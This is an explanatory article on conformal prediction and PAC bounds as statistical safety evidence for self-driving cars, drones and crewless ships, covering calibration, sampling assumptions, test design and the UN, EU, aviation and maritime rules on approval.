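# Statistical safety guarantees for self-driving cars, drones and ships: conformal and PAC methods, and how they differ from formal verification

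## What a statistical safety guarantee says and what it assumes

A statistical safety guarantee is a bound, computed from sampled data, on how often a machine will violate a safety requirement. An example is that, with 95% confidence, a drone will hit an obstacle on fewer than 1 in 100 flights of the kind sampled. Engineers use such bounds for self-driving cars, drones and crewless ships because these machines depend on neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers that a computer has fitted to examples. Nobody can work out in advance what error a network of that size will make on a new camera image, but engineers can run it on many images, record the errors, and calculate a limit on how large the next error is likely to be. Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to construct a region that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. "Probably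 approximately correct" (PAC) bounds also account for the risk that, by chance, the sample makes the machine look safer than it is.

### The machine and the evidence about it

For about two decades, engineers built self-driving car software as a chain of four modules (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*). Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects with positions and velocities. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. The same stages fit a drone or a ship, except that control sets rotor speeds or a rudder angle. Neural networks now handle much of perception and prediction.

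Some manufacturers have replaced the whole chain from camera to actuator with a single network, a design called end-to-end. Tesla did this in version 12 of its driving software, released in 2024. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of such designs, finds that they usually keep internal structure but train it around the final driving behaviour. It also identifies a weakness of the older chain, which is that a perception module can do well on detection metrics that have little to do with what the planner needs. A bound on perception error therefore does not by itself bound crashes, and a further argument is needed to connect the two. Where one network does everything, there may be no intermediate error to bound, which leaves only the driving itself to measure.

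An engineer can prove that a ship's heading error dies away, because the controller that corrects it follows a handful of equations. A pedestrian detector can't be proved correct in this way, because nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels are pedestrians. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) attributes the fragility of learned components to the difficulty of the optimisation problem in training, differences between training data and conditions of use, and a lack of robustness in the trained models. A classifier may give the label "pedestrian" a score of 0.97, but *Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2023) points out that such scores can be arbitrarily overfitted, and there is no guarantee that labels scored 0.97 are right 97% of the time.

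Three kinds of evidence can support a safety claim about a self-driving car, drone or ship. A formal proof shows that a mathematical model of the system meets its specification for every allowed input. A statistical bound uses sampled trials to put an upper limit on the probability of failure. An operating record counts what happened in service. For example, the robotaxi company Waymo reports over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers.

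Statistical bounds can account for the complexity of real environments, which is hard to model. However, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) observes that purely data-driven methods often ignore what engineers already know about a vehicle's dynamics, which makes their guarantees too conservative.

### Trials, and what "distribution-free" leaves assumed

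A statistical bound is stated per trial, where a trial is one independent draw from the conditions of use, such as one encounter with another vessel, one trip, or one environment that a drone must cross. The failure probability is the chance that a new trial violates the safety requirement. Confidence is how often the sampling procedure would yield a true bound if it were repeated with new data.

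The choice of trial matters. *Which Configuration Can Do the Job?* (2026) studies modular robots that split apart and rejoin, and that must judge hundreds of times per episode whether a configuration can do the task. If each judgement rests on a bound that is right 90% of the time, at least one bound in the episode will almost surely be wrong. With 100 independent judgements, the chance that all the bounds are right is about 1 in 38,000. The robot also chooses the configuration with the best-looking bound, which increases the risk because that choice favours bounds that are too high. The paper therefore treats the whole episode as one trial, and requires that in at least 90% of episodes no bound is too high.

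Two assumptions about sampling recur throughout the field. Data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each sample comes separately from one unchanging source. Data are exchangeable when every reordering is as probable as the original order. All i.i.d. data are exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. Suppose a test team tosses a coin to choose between a foggy day and a clear one, then records all its encounters on the chosen day. The encounters are exchangeable if every order is equally probable, as we assume here, but they are not independent, because fog in the first encounter implies fog in the rest. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives a small numerical example that also mixes two simpler sources. Successive frames of one video are normally not even exchangeable, because frame 11 looks much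 more like frame 10 than like frame 300, and shuffling would destroy that pattern.

A distribution-free guarantee is valid for any data distribution, provided the sampling assumption holds. Engineers need not assume that errors follow a bell curve or that the network performs well, but they must assume that the sampled trials and future trials come from the same distribution, and that they recorded the true outcomes correctly. A bound computed from encounters logged in Phoenix sunshine does not apply to driving in Boston snow, because the change in conditions, known as distribution shift, breaks the sampling assumption.

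### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used form of conformal prediction splits the data into a training set and a calibration set. The user chooses a tolerated error rate α in advance, and the method then runs as follows.

1. Train the predictor on the first part of the data, then freeze it.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number saying how wrong a prediction was. For a predicted position the usual choice is the distance to the true position.
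3. Compute the score on each of the n trials in the calibration set, which played no part in the training.
4. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets mean "round up to a whole number".
5. In a new trial, form the set of all outcomes whose score would not exceed the threshold.

For example, a car might predict where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. The team has 19 calibration encounters and sets α at 0.10. Since (19+1) × 0.90 = 18, the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 prediction errors. If that error is 1.4 metres, the car draws a disc of radius 1.4 metres around each new predicted position, and the disc will contain the pedestrian with probability at least 90%.

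The proof uses only the rank of the new encounter's error when it is sorted together with the 19 old ones. If all 20 errors are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new error is equally likely to hold any of the 20 places in the sorted list. It lies within the threshold exactly when at most 17 of the old errors are smaller, which puts it in one of the first 18 places. The chance of that is 18/20, or 90%, and ties can only raise it. The proof does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or the inside of the network, so the method suits components that nobody can analyse. The formula uses n+1 because the new error also takes up a place in the ranking.

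For other values of n and α, (n+1)(1−α) is rarely a whole number, and rounding it up makes the coverage slightly higher than the target. For a continuous score, the excess is at most 1/(n+1). If the required rank is larger than n, the only valid threshold is infinity, and the region contains every possible outcome. Lindemann and colleagues note that a finite threshold requires n to be at least (1−α)/α, which is 9 trials for 90% coverage, 999 for 99.9%, and 999,999 for a miss rate of one in a million.

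The predictor must be frozen before calibration. If the team had also trained it on the 19 calibration encounters, its errors on them would tend to be smaller than its errors on new ones, and the new score would no longer be equally likely to hold any rank. A poor predictor does not invalidate the guarantee, but it can make the guarantee useless, because large errors lead to a large threshold and perhaps a disc so wide that the car can never move. Angelopoulos and Bates place the most emphasis on the choice of score, where engineers can apply their knowledge of the problem.

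Lindemann and colleagues ran the procedure on a simulated robot that must visit two places whose positions it knows only through noisy sensors. They scored each run by the larger of the two sensor errors, so each run counts as one trial. The planner tightens the task's tolerance by the conformal threshold. They repeated the experiment 500 times at each calibration size, with a target of 95%. The sensor errors stayed within the threshold in 96.3% of repetitions with 100 calibration runs, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. Chance produces deviations of about a percentage point in 500 repetitions. However, each repetition used a fresh calibration set, while an operator in the field has only one.

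### One calibration set, or the average over many

The 90% in the pedestrian example is marginal coverage, a success rate averaged over both calibration draws and test cases. A team that happens to log 19 easy encounters will set its threshold too low, and the error will affect every later trip until someone recalibrates. The rank argument allows for this because other teams will have logged hard encounters and set their thresholds too high. But the first team's passengers would want to know the coverage of the threshold in their own car, which the 90% average does not give.

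Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, worked out how that coverage varies when the data are i.i.d. Each score can be replaced by the share of all possible trials that have a smaller score. If the score is continuous, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution was. The threshold's true coverage is its own share, so with 19 trials it has the same distribution as the 18th smallest of 19 independent uniform random numbers, which is Beta(18, 2). In general, the true coverage of a threshold at rank k among n scores follows Beta(k, n+1−k), with mean k/(n+1). If the score is not continuous, this distribution tends to shift towards higher coverage and never shifts lower.

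The table compares 19 calibration trials with 999, both at α = 0.10.

| | n = 19 | n = 999 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 18th smallest score | 900th smallest score |
| Law of the true coverage | Beta(18, 2) | Beta(900, 100) |
| Mean coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Standard deviation | 6.5 points | 0.9 points |
| Range holding the middle 90% of calibration sets | 77% to 98% | 88.4% to 91.5% |
| Chance that true coverage is below 80% | about 8% | under 1 in 100 million |

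Both columns have the same marginal guarantee, but about one in twelve teams that calibrate on 19 encounters will drive with discs that miss the pedestrian more than twice as often as intended. With 999 encounters, this practically never happens. The spread in miss rates across teams shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as much data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), an earlier version of the tutorial by Angelopoulos and Bates, recommends around 1,000 calibration points for most purposes.

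Coverage measured on a finite batch of test trials will vary somewhat more than this. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derived the exact distribution of this measured coverage and showed that, for a given batch size, it depends only on α and the number of calibration trials. A team can therefore use it to tell chance variation from a fault in its code.

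Exchangeability is enough for marginal coverage, but a guarantee for the particular calibration set in hand needs i.i.d. data, so that the sampled scores approach the true distribution as n grows. Suppose a team shuffles a fixed log of 20 encounters, calibrates on the first 19 and tests on the last. The threshold succeeds in 90% of all shuffles, but once the 19 are known, so is the twentieth, and coverage for that calibration set is either 100% or zero. The guarantee also needs separate data for training and calibration. Full conformal prediction, a variant that retrains the model for every candidate outcome to avoid dividing the data, keeps marginal coverage, but Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial score for which it has almost no coverage on a fraction of datasets close to α.

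### Reading a PAC guarantee

Because the distribution of the coverage is known, a team can correct for it by choosing a higher rank. With 999 scores, the 900th smallest gives a true coverage below 90% on nearly half of all calibration sets, while the 915th does so on just under 5%. The 915th score therefore gives calibration-conditional coverage, meaning that with 95% confidence over the calibration data, it covers at least 90% of new trials. Vovk also gives a simpler but cruder recipe, which lowers the tolerated error rate from α to α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the accepted chance of a calibration set that gives too little coverage. Here it would select the 939th score and make the disc wider than necessary. With 19 scores, no rank gives 95% confidence of at least 90% coverage, because even the largest score falls short on 13.5% of calibration sets (0.9^19). At least 29 scores are needed.

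The corrected statement is an example of a PAC guarantee, whose general form is

P over the data drawn [ P over a new trial (failure) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, find this same form in conformal prediction, in bounds from counting failures in fresh trials, and in an optimisation method that fits a region to sampled runs. All three assume i.i.d. data. The definition of a failure varies between uses, so readers should check it first. In conformal prediction, a failure is an outcome outside the predicted region. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, criticise several published safety analyses that mistook such a guarantee for an estimate of how often the system is unsafe. A predictor can reach its promised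 coverage by returning the set of all possible outcomes often enough, so coverage doesn't measure the rate of collisions.

The inner probability, ε, is the rate at which this threshold, in this car, will fail over a long run of new encounters from the same source, both easy and hard, with the data held fixed. The outer probability, 1 − δ, concerns the data. If 100 teams each collected their own 999 encounters and used the 915th score, about 95 of them would have a miss rate of 10% or less. The other five or so would have a higher rate and could not tell this from their data. Each team's miss rate is a fixed but unknown number, and the 95% describes how reliable the procedure is. Coppola and Mazo, as well as Dietrich and colleagues, add that the team must fix the error rate before it looks at the calibration scores. Choosing the rate afterwards to match the observed violations voids the guarantee.

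Averaged over calibration datasets and new trials, the probability of failure is at most ε + δ, because in the worst case an unlucky dataset leads to failure every time. An ε of one in a million with a δ of 5% therefore still allows an average failure probability of about 5%. Reducing δ takes fewer extra trials than reducing ε. When the threshold is the largest score, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence at 90% coverage raises the number of calibration trials from 29 to 66, whereas going from 90% to 99% coverage at 95% confidence raises it from 29 to 299. With thousands of samples, Dietrich and colleagues can set δ at one in a billion in their experiments.

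## What has to be shown for a car, a drone or a ship

A PAC guarantee bounds the probability that a new trial will fail. Before sampling can test whether a car is safe, engineers must decide what counts as a failure, what counts as one trial, which conditions the trials come from, and what failure rate is tolerable.

### From "safe" to a testable claim

A specification states what must hold in every trial, precisely enough for a program to label each recorded trial a pass or a failure. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, contains some such requirements. For example, suppose another vehicle cuts in and the driverless car is closing on it at 60 km/h. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds 1.64 seconds and the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. This threshold assumes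 braking at 6 m/s², which accounts for 1.39 seconds, and adds 0.25 seconds for the brakes to start and build up force. The regulation also requires a car to "maintain appropriate distances from other road users", but a program can't check this until someone chooses a distance.

The choice of failure also determines how much data a team needs. Deaths are too rare to count in most test programmes, so engineers often count near misses or short following distances instead. A European Commission study, listed by the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs among the UN papers of October 2026, checked such substitutes against 1,402 recorded crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Someone given one crash and one stretch of normal driving could pick out the crash about 88% of the time using the distance to the vehicle ahead, and about 83% of the time using time to collision. A bound on short following distances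 is therefore evidence about crashes, but turning it into a crash rate requires a further assumption about how often short following distances lead to crashes.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. The EU regulation lists rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, road markings, road category and geographical area among the conditions that the vehicle must recognise. Such a list doesn't show how often each condition occurs, which affects the failure probability. Suppose a car fails in 1% of foggy encounters and 0.01% of clear ones. With the same approved domain, its overall failure probability is about 1 in 5,000 where 1% of encounters are foggy, and about 1 in 900 where 10% are. To describe these frequencies, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025)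 borrows the operational profile from software engineering, where it means a probability distribution over the inputs a program will meet in use. A bound computed from samples applies to one operational profile, which the team has to specify.

### Frames, encounters, trips and hours

A team that tests a pedestrian detector on ten independent drives has only ten independent trials, however many frames the camera records, because frames from the same drive share conditions such as low sun. Suppose the camera records ten frames a second and the detector works on all 180,000 frames from ten half-hour drives. Counting each frame as a separate trial would put the failure probability per frame below about 1 in 60,000 with 95% confidence. If low sun blinds the camera for the whole of one drive in twenty, the true probability is 5%, or 3,000 times that limit. The chance that all ten drives escape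 low sun, so that the team sees no failures, is 0.95^10, or 60%.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames in each drive and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two frames from the same drive. Dividing the number of frames by the design effect gives the number of independent frames that would estimate the failure rate equally well. In the low-sun example, all frames of a drive succeed or fail together, so ρ is 1 and the 180,000 frames are equivalent to ten independent ones. If ρ were 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 100, and recording more frames per second would barely increase that number.

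A team can draw one frame at random from each drive, which gives independent trials if the drives are independent. It can also score each drive by its worst moment, so the bound covers the whole drive. Encounters on the same trip are also dependent, though less strongly than frames, because they share the weather, the road and the vehicle's faults. Zhao and colleagues accept a trip, a mission or a scenario as the unit if the team can justify the i.i.d. assumption at that level. They also warn that software updates and changing surroundings can alter the failure probability while the team is collecting data.

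Regulators and the public usually think in hours or miles, so a bound per encounter needs converting:

expected failures per hour = encounters per hour × failure probability per encounter.

Suppose a driverless car meets 20 pedestrians an hour, and its makers have shown that it hits a pedestrian in at most 1 encounter in 10,000. That allows 0.002 collisions an hour, or one every 500 hours. A car that operates for 2,000 hours a year could therefore average four collisions a year. If its encounters are independent, the chance of at least one collision in a year could be as high as 98%. Four collisions a year is a rate, which can exceed 1, unlike a probability. Zhao and colleagues note that people often confuse rates with probabilities, although the two need different statistical models.

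Suppose also that one such collision in 100 kills the pedestrian. The car could then cause 2 × 10⁻⁵ deaths an hour, which is 200 times the 10⁻⁷ that the European Commission gives as an indication of acceptable risk. To stay within that figure, the car could hit a pedestrian in at most 1 encounter in 2 million, and the limit would be lower still if the total included deaths from collisions with cyclists and other vehicles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour is one death per 300 million miles.

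The multiplication is valid even if encounters within an hour depend on one another, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. But the encounter rate is also an estimate. If the limits on the encounter rate and the failure probability each hold with 95% confidence, their product is only guaranteed to hold with 90% confidence. The pedestrian disc from the previous section, which misses at most one pedestrian in ten on average, could miss two an hour at this encounter rate, though few of those misses would end in a collision.

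### Testing by miles or by scenarios

In mile-based testing, a vehicle builds up mileage and meets situations as they arise. Manufacturers largely resist relying on this method because of its cost and risk, and favour scenario-based testing, in which engineers construct dangerous situations in simulation or on a test track. Zhao and colleagues ask what can be inferred about risk on the road from scenario-based tests. They measure this risk by the probability of failure per scenario, which is the chance that the vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from its operational profile.

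Engineers usually sort scenarios into types, such as a pedestrian crossing from behind a parked van, and vary speeds and distances within each type. The overall probability of failure per scenario is then

θ = θ₁w₁ + θ₂w₂ + … + θₙwₙ,

where θᵢ is the failure probability within type i and wᵢ is the share of real scenarios that belong to that type. A test campaign can estimate each θᵢ, but the weights have to come from observed traffic. Within each type, the team must also draw its tests as real traffic would, or correct the results for having chosen harder ones. A campaign that covers every type on its list therefore still yields no failure probability without this information.

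Testing is also used to find faults, and Zhao and colleagues show that neither method is always better for this. In their simplest model, a vehicle has one fault, a single failure reveals it, and the repair is perfect. Suppose the fault affects 1 in 10,000 real scenarios and occurs in only one of ten scenario types. A team can run 10,000 tests, either drawing them from real traffic or running 1,000 of each type. Their formulas give the average failure probability that remains after testing and repair.

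| Share of real scenarios belonging to the faulty type | Remaining after mile-based testing | Remaining after scenario-based testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37 per million | under 0.01 per million |
| 10% | 37 per million | 37 per million |
| 50% | 37 per million | 82 per million |

Scenario-based testing is far better when the fault lies in a rare type of scenario, because ordinary driving would seldom include it. It is worse when the type is common, because nine-tenths of the tests cover other types. The number of faults found is a poor measure of how well either method works. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation, so repairing many of them would barely have changed the failure rate.

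Most scenario tests run in simulation, where the failure rate may differ from the real one. Zhao and colleagues propose a measure called risk estimation fidelity. A simulator passes if its estimate of the failure probability is within a set tolerance of the real-world estimate, with a set confidence. In their invented example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The two estimates must agree to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, but the calculated confidence is only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises it to 91%. After the engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and just passes.

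The team then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and estimates a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a narrow margin of error. Adding the tolerance on both sides gives a range of 0.7% to 5.0% for the real rate, with 90% confidence. By the same approximation, the 500 road scenarios alone give a 90% range of 2.1% to 4.7%. The simulated runs don't narrow the range here because the tolerance outweighs the precision they add, and tightening the tolerance would take more road data. The procedure also lets engineers adjust the simulator until it agrees with the same 500 road scenarios, which makes agreement by chance more likely. In the published abstract, Zhao and colleagues call this part of the work a first step.

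### Cars: a safety case instead of a single number

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 covers countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. A United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gives those countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a treaty to which the United States belongs. Each signatory to that treaty then decides how much of such a text to bring into national law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

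The central principle of the January draft was that the vehicle must be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no single performance figure and relied on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to go on sale.

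A statistical bound can support one claim in such an argument. A manufacturer might use sampled trips to support a claim that its car has an injury crash on fewer than 1 trip in 100,000. It would need separate evidence that the bound's sampling assumptions hold and that the software on sale is the software it tested, because an assessor who rejects either has no reason to accept the figure.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the paragraphs of Regulation No. 185 on testing. The manufacturer must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it uses to judge that its tests cover the operational design domain, and assessors consider simulation, test-track and real-world results together. "Coverage" here means how fully the tests represent driving situations, which is unrelated to the coverage of a conformal prediction set. The quoted paragraphs include real-world testing,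 and none of them supports the claim by Foretellix, which sells software for measuring test coverage, that miles driven do not count as evidence under the regulation.

Drafts of the official guidance suggest that regulators were reluctant to prescribe statistical methods. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed a text on how manufacturers should choose their scenarios. This version dropped references to statistical methods for deciding the number of tests and encouraged manufacturers to justify the number themselves (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). A British proposal from May would leave manufacturers to explain how they apply the human-driver standard (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). They could compare the vehicle with a reference driver or assess its behaviour directly. Comparing the vehicle with human drivers requires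 a second estimate, of how often those drivers fail in the same conditions, and that estimate has its own margin of error.

The EU regulation of 2022 requires manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria, but a footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Showing this rate from driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk. The application form has an entry for the "uncertainty of the results", where a confidence statement would fit naturally, but the form prescribes no method. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026, mainly to add requirements for automated valet parking, and left the footnote unchanged.

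The UN and EU rules both allow a statistical bound as evidence, but manufacturers can seek approval without one. The United States is still revising its voluntary guidance. Its regulator has listed the safety case as a possible chapter in the guidance and is taking comments until July 2027.

### Drones: the risk ratio

A pilot is expected to see other aircraft and keep clear of them. A drone out of its operator's sight needs a detect-and-avoid system to do this, and aviation standards judge such systems by their risk ratio:

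risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it).

Both probabilities are per encounter. A near mid-air collision usually means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Engineers build a statistical model of encounters from recorded air traffic, draw many simulated encounters from it, and run each one twice, once with the system on and once with it off. SORA, a widely used method for assessing the risk of drone operations that the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts, sets maximum risk ratios of 0.66, 0.33 and 0.1 for airspace of increasing collision risk.

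Suppose that 2,000 simulated encounters end in a near collision when the system is off. With the system on, 140 of these still do, and its manoeuvres cause 40 new near collisions. The risk ratio is 180/2,000, or 0.09, which is below the strictest ceiling of 0.1. But the 95% upper confidence limit is about 0.101, so a system whose true ratio is slightly above 0.1 could have produced this result by chance. Four times as many simulated encounters with the same proportions would lower that limit to about 0.096. The risk ratio is therefore a statistical requirement, and the team needs a confidence limit as well as an estimate to bound it.

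Running more simulations cannot correct a wrong encounter model. If real gliders fly in ways that the model doesn't include, the calculated limit does not apply to them. The risk ratio compares near-collision risk with and without the system, so a drone with a ratio of 0.1 in crowded airspace may have more near collisions per hour than one with a ratio of 0.5 over empty sea. Converting the ratio to an hourly rate requires the number of encounters per hour and the share of them that would end in a near collision without the system.

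EASA's work on machine learning addresses the learned components themselves. Its March 2024 concept paper includes an objective that applicants provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a trained model may perform in use than on the data used to develop it. PAC methods produce bounds of this kind. However, the concept paper was guidance for early applicants and covered only systems that assist people or work in a team with them, so it excluded drones that fly without human oversight. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation.

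### Ships: rules written for seafarers

The international collision regulations of 1972, known as COLREGs, bind ships with or without a crew on board. When two power-driven vessels are crossing, for example, the one that has the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way. It must act in "ample time" and pass at a "safe distance", but the regulations don't define these in minutes or metres, because they rely on the judgement of experienced seafarers. They also don't specify an acceptable failure rate or a statistical test. A team has to choose its own time and distance thresholds before it can estimate a failure probability from samples, and two teams with different thresholds will calculate different probabilities for the same ship.

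*On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (Porres, Azimi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 132 papers on ship navigation and collision avoidance from the preceding decade. Of these, 82% defined safety by how close two ships would come, or how soon, if neither changed course or speed. Only 48% had compliance with COLREGs as a goal. The others could count a wide pass as safe even if the ship had turned the wrong way and confused the vessel it was avoiding. For validation, 86 papers used simulation, with 1 to 12 scenarios each, three used a real or model boat, and the rest reported none. Twelve successes would not rule out a failure rate of 20% even if the scenarios were random draws, and most papers used scenarios designed by hand.

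Porres and colleagues propose using a neural network to find difficult scenarios automatically. The network learns which starting positions and speeds are likely to cause trouble and selects those for simulation. The researchers tested a collision-avoidance algorithm on 6,000 scenarios, most of them challenging. This helps find faults, but the share of failures in such a set is not a failure probability, because the network selected the scenarios for being difficult.

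The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) describes it as goal-based, meaning that it sets aims a ship must meet but leaves room in how to meet them. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms, and gCaptain reports that it currently applies to cargo ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*, experience with this version will inform a mandatory one, which the IMO expects to adopt by 1 July 2030 and bring into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, no IMO code for autonomous ships can require an owner to produce a statistical bound. The country whose flag the ship flies decides what evidence is sufficient, and an owner who offers a bound will have to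 persuade that country's authorities that the chosen thresholds and encounters are right.

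## Setting safety margins and alarms from predictions of other traffic

To avoid collisions, a self-driving car must plan around where pedestrians and other vehicles will be over the next several seconds. Neural networks can forecast complex movements, but many give no calibrated measure of their uncertainty, which can lead to unsafe plans when a forecast is wrong, according to the survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026). Older forecasting methods such as the Kalman filter estimate their uncertainty, but typically assume a particular model of motion and errors that follow a bell curve. Engineers can instead use a conformal limit on the forecaster's error as an extra distance for the planner to keep, or as the threshold for an alarm.

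### From prediction errors to a distance constraint

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method on which most later work builds. It combines conformal prediction, which sets the safety margin from recorded encounters, with model predictive control. In model predictive control, a vehicle computes a path several seconds ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again from new observations.

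1. Record n encounters, including the full tracks of the people and vehicles nearby.
2. Run the frozen predictor on each recording as if it were live, and measure the distance between predicted and true positions at each future time step. If there are several pedestrians, keep the largest of their errors.
3. For each time step, take the conformal threshold of the n errors as a radius.
4. Make the planner keep that radius as extra distance.

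The constraint on the planner is

‖x_τ − ŷ_τ‖ ≥ d + C_τ for every time step τ in the plan,

where x_τ is the car's planned position, ŷ_τ is the pedestrian's predicted position, d is the distance the car must keep, and C_τ is the radius. If d is 0.5 metres and the radius is 1.4 metres, the car must stay 1.9 metres from the predicted position. Whenever the pedestrian's true position y_τ is within the radius, the triangle inequality gives

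‖x_τ − y_τ‖ ≥ ‖x_τ − ŷ_τ‖ − ‖ŷ_τ − y_τ‖ ≥ (d + C_τ) − C_τ = d.

The car therefore keeps the required distance at least as often as the radius covers the pedestrian's true position, provided that pedestrians do not change their paths in response to the car. A later section discusses this assumption. The method also works for safety measures other than distance if there is a known limit L on how much the measure can change per metre of error in the other party's predicted position. The planner then keeps a margin of L × C_τ in that measure.

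### One guarantee for many time steps

A plan with 20 time steps has 20 radii, and the pedestrian must stay within the corresponding radius at every step. If each radius fails in 5% of encounters, the chance that at least one fails could be far higher than 5%. By the union bound, this chance is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities, regardless of how the errors depend on one another. Lindemann and colleagues therefore divide the tolerated error rate α by the number of steps and calibrate each radius at the smaller rate.

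Splitting α across time steps requires a lot of data. With 199 recorded encounters and α = 0.05, a single threshold is the 190th smallest error, since 200 × 0.95 = 190. Splitting α evenly over 20 steps leaves 0.0025 for each, and 200 × 0.9975 = 199.5, so each threshold would have to be the 200th smallest error. There are only 199 errors per step, so the radius is infinite and no path satisfies the constraint.

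The alternative is to give each encounter one score for its whole trajectory:

S = the largest value of e_τ / s_τ over all time steps τ,

where e_τ is the prediction error at step τ and s_τ is a typical error at that step. If q is the conformal threshold for S, the radius at step τ is q × s_τ, and all 20 radii hold together with probability at least 1 − α.

| | α split over 20 steps | One score per encounter |
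|---|---|---|
| Error rate for each threshold | 0.25% | 5% |
| Fewest encounters for a finite radius | 399 | 19 |
| Threshold from 199 encounters | infinite | 190th smallest score |
| Threshold from 399 encounters | largest error at each step | 380th smallest score |

Dividing by s_τ keeps the near-term radii small. Suppose the typical error grows evenly from 5 centimetres at the first step to 1 metre at the twentieth, and q is 2.2. The radius then grows from 11 centimetres to 2.2 metres. Without the division, the last step would usually determine the score, and the car would have to keep roughly 2 metres of extra distance from the pedestrian's predicted position even at the first step. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, choose the scaling by optimisation on an additional dataset, separate from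 the calibration data. They demonstrate the method on forecasts of pedestrians and of a fighter jet's altitude.

The first experiment by Lindemann and colleagues shows how conservative the union bound can be. A simulated robot had to pass three simulated pedestrians within 20 time steps of an eighth of a second each. The team calibrated on 2,000 trajectories with α = 0.05. In 498 of 500 new trials, the pedestrians stayed within the radii at all 20 steps, a miss rate of 0.4%, while the guarantee allowed 5%. The union bound is only tight if misses at different steps never happen in the same trial, but a pedestrian who is far from the predicted position at one step is usually still far from it at the next. If misses always happened together, the rate would be about 0.25% (5% divided by 20 steps), close to the observed 0.4%.

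Replanning reduces the margins as well. Because the robot carries out only the first step of each plan, the guarantee for the whole trip requires only that the error of each one-step-ahead prediction stays within its radius. The radii for later steps are larger and help keep the robot out of places from which it would have no safe next move. In the 500 trials, the average objective value, which penalised high speeds and therefore long detours, was 414 when the robot followed its initial plan to the end and 367 when it replanned.

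### When the planner finds no path

The guarantee applies only if the planner finds a path that satisfies the constraint every time it replans. In a crowd, the discs around the predicted positions may overlap and block the whole street. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. A trial can end in a violation only if a pedestrian leaves a radius or the planner fails to find a path, so

P(violation) ≤ α + P(the planner finds no path at some point in the trial).

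The second term can be much larger than the first, and is probably largest in crowded encounters, where a collision is also more likely.

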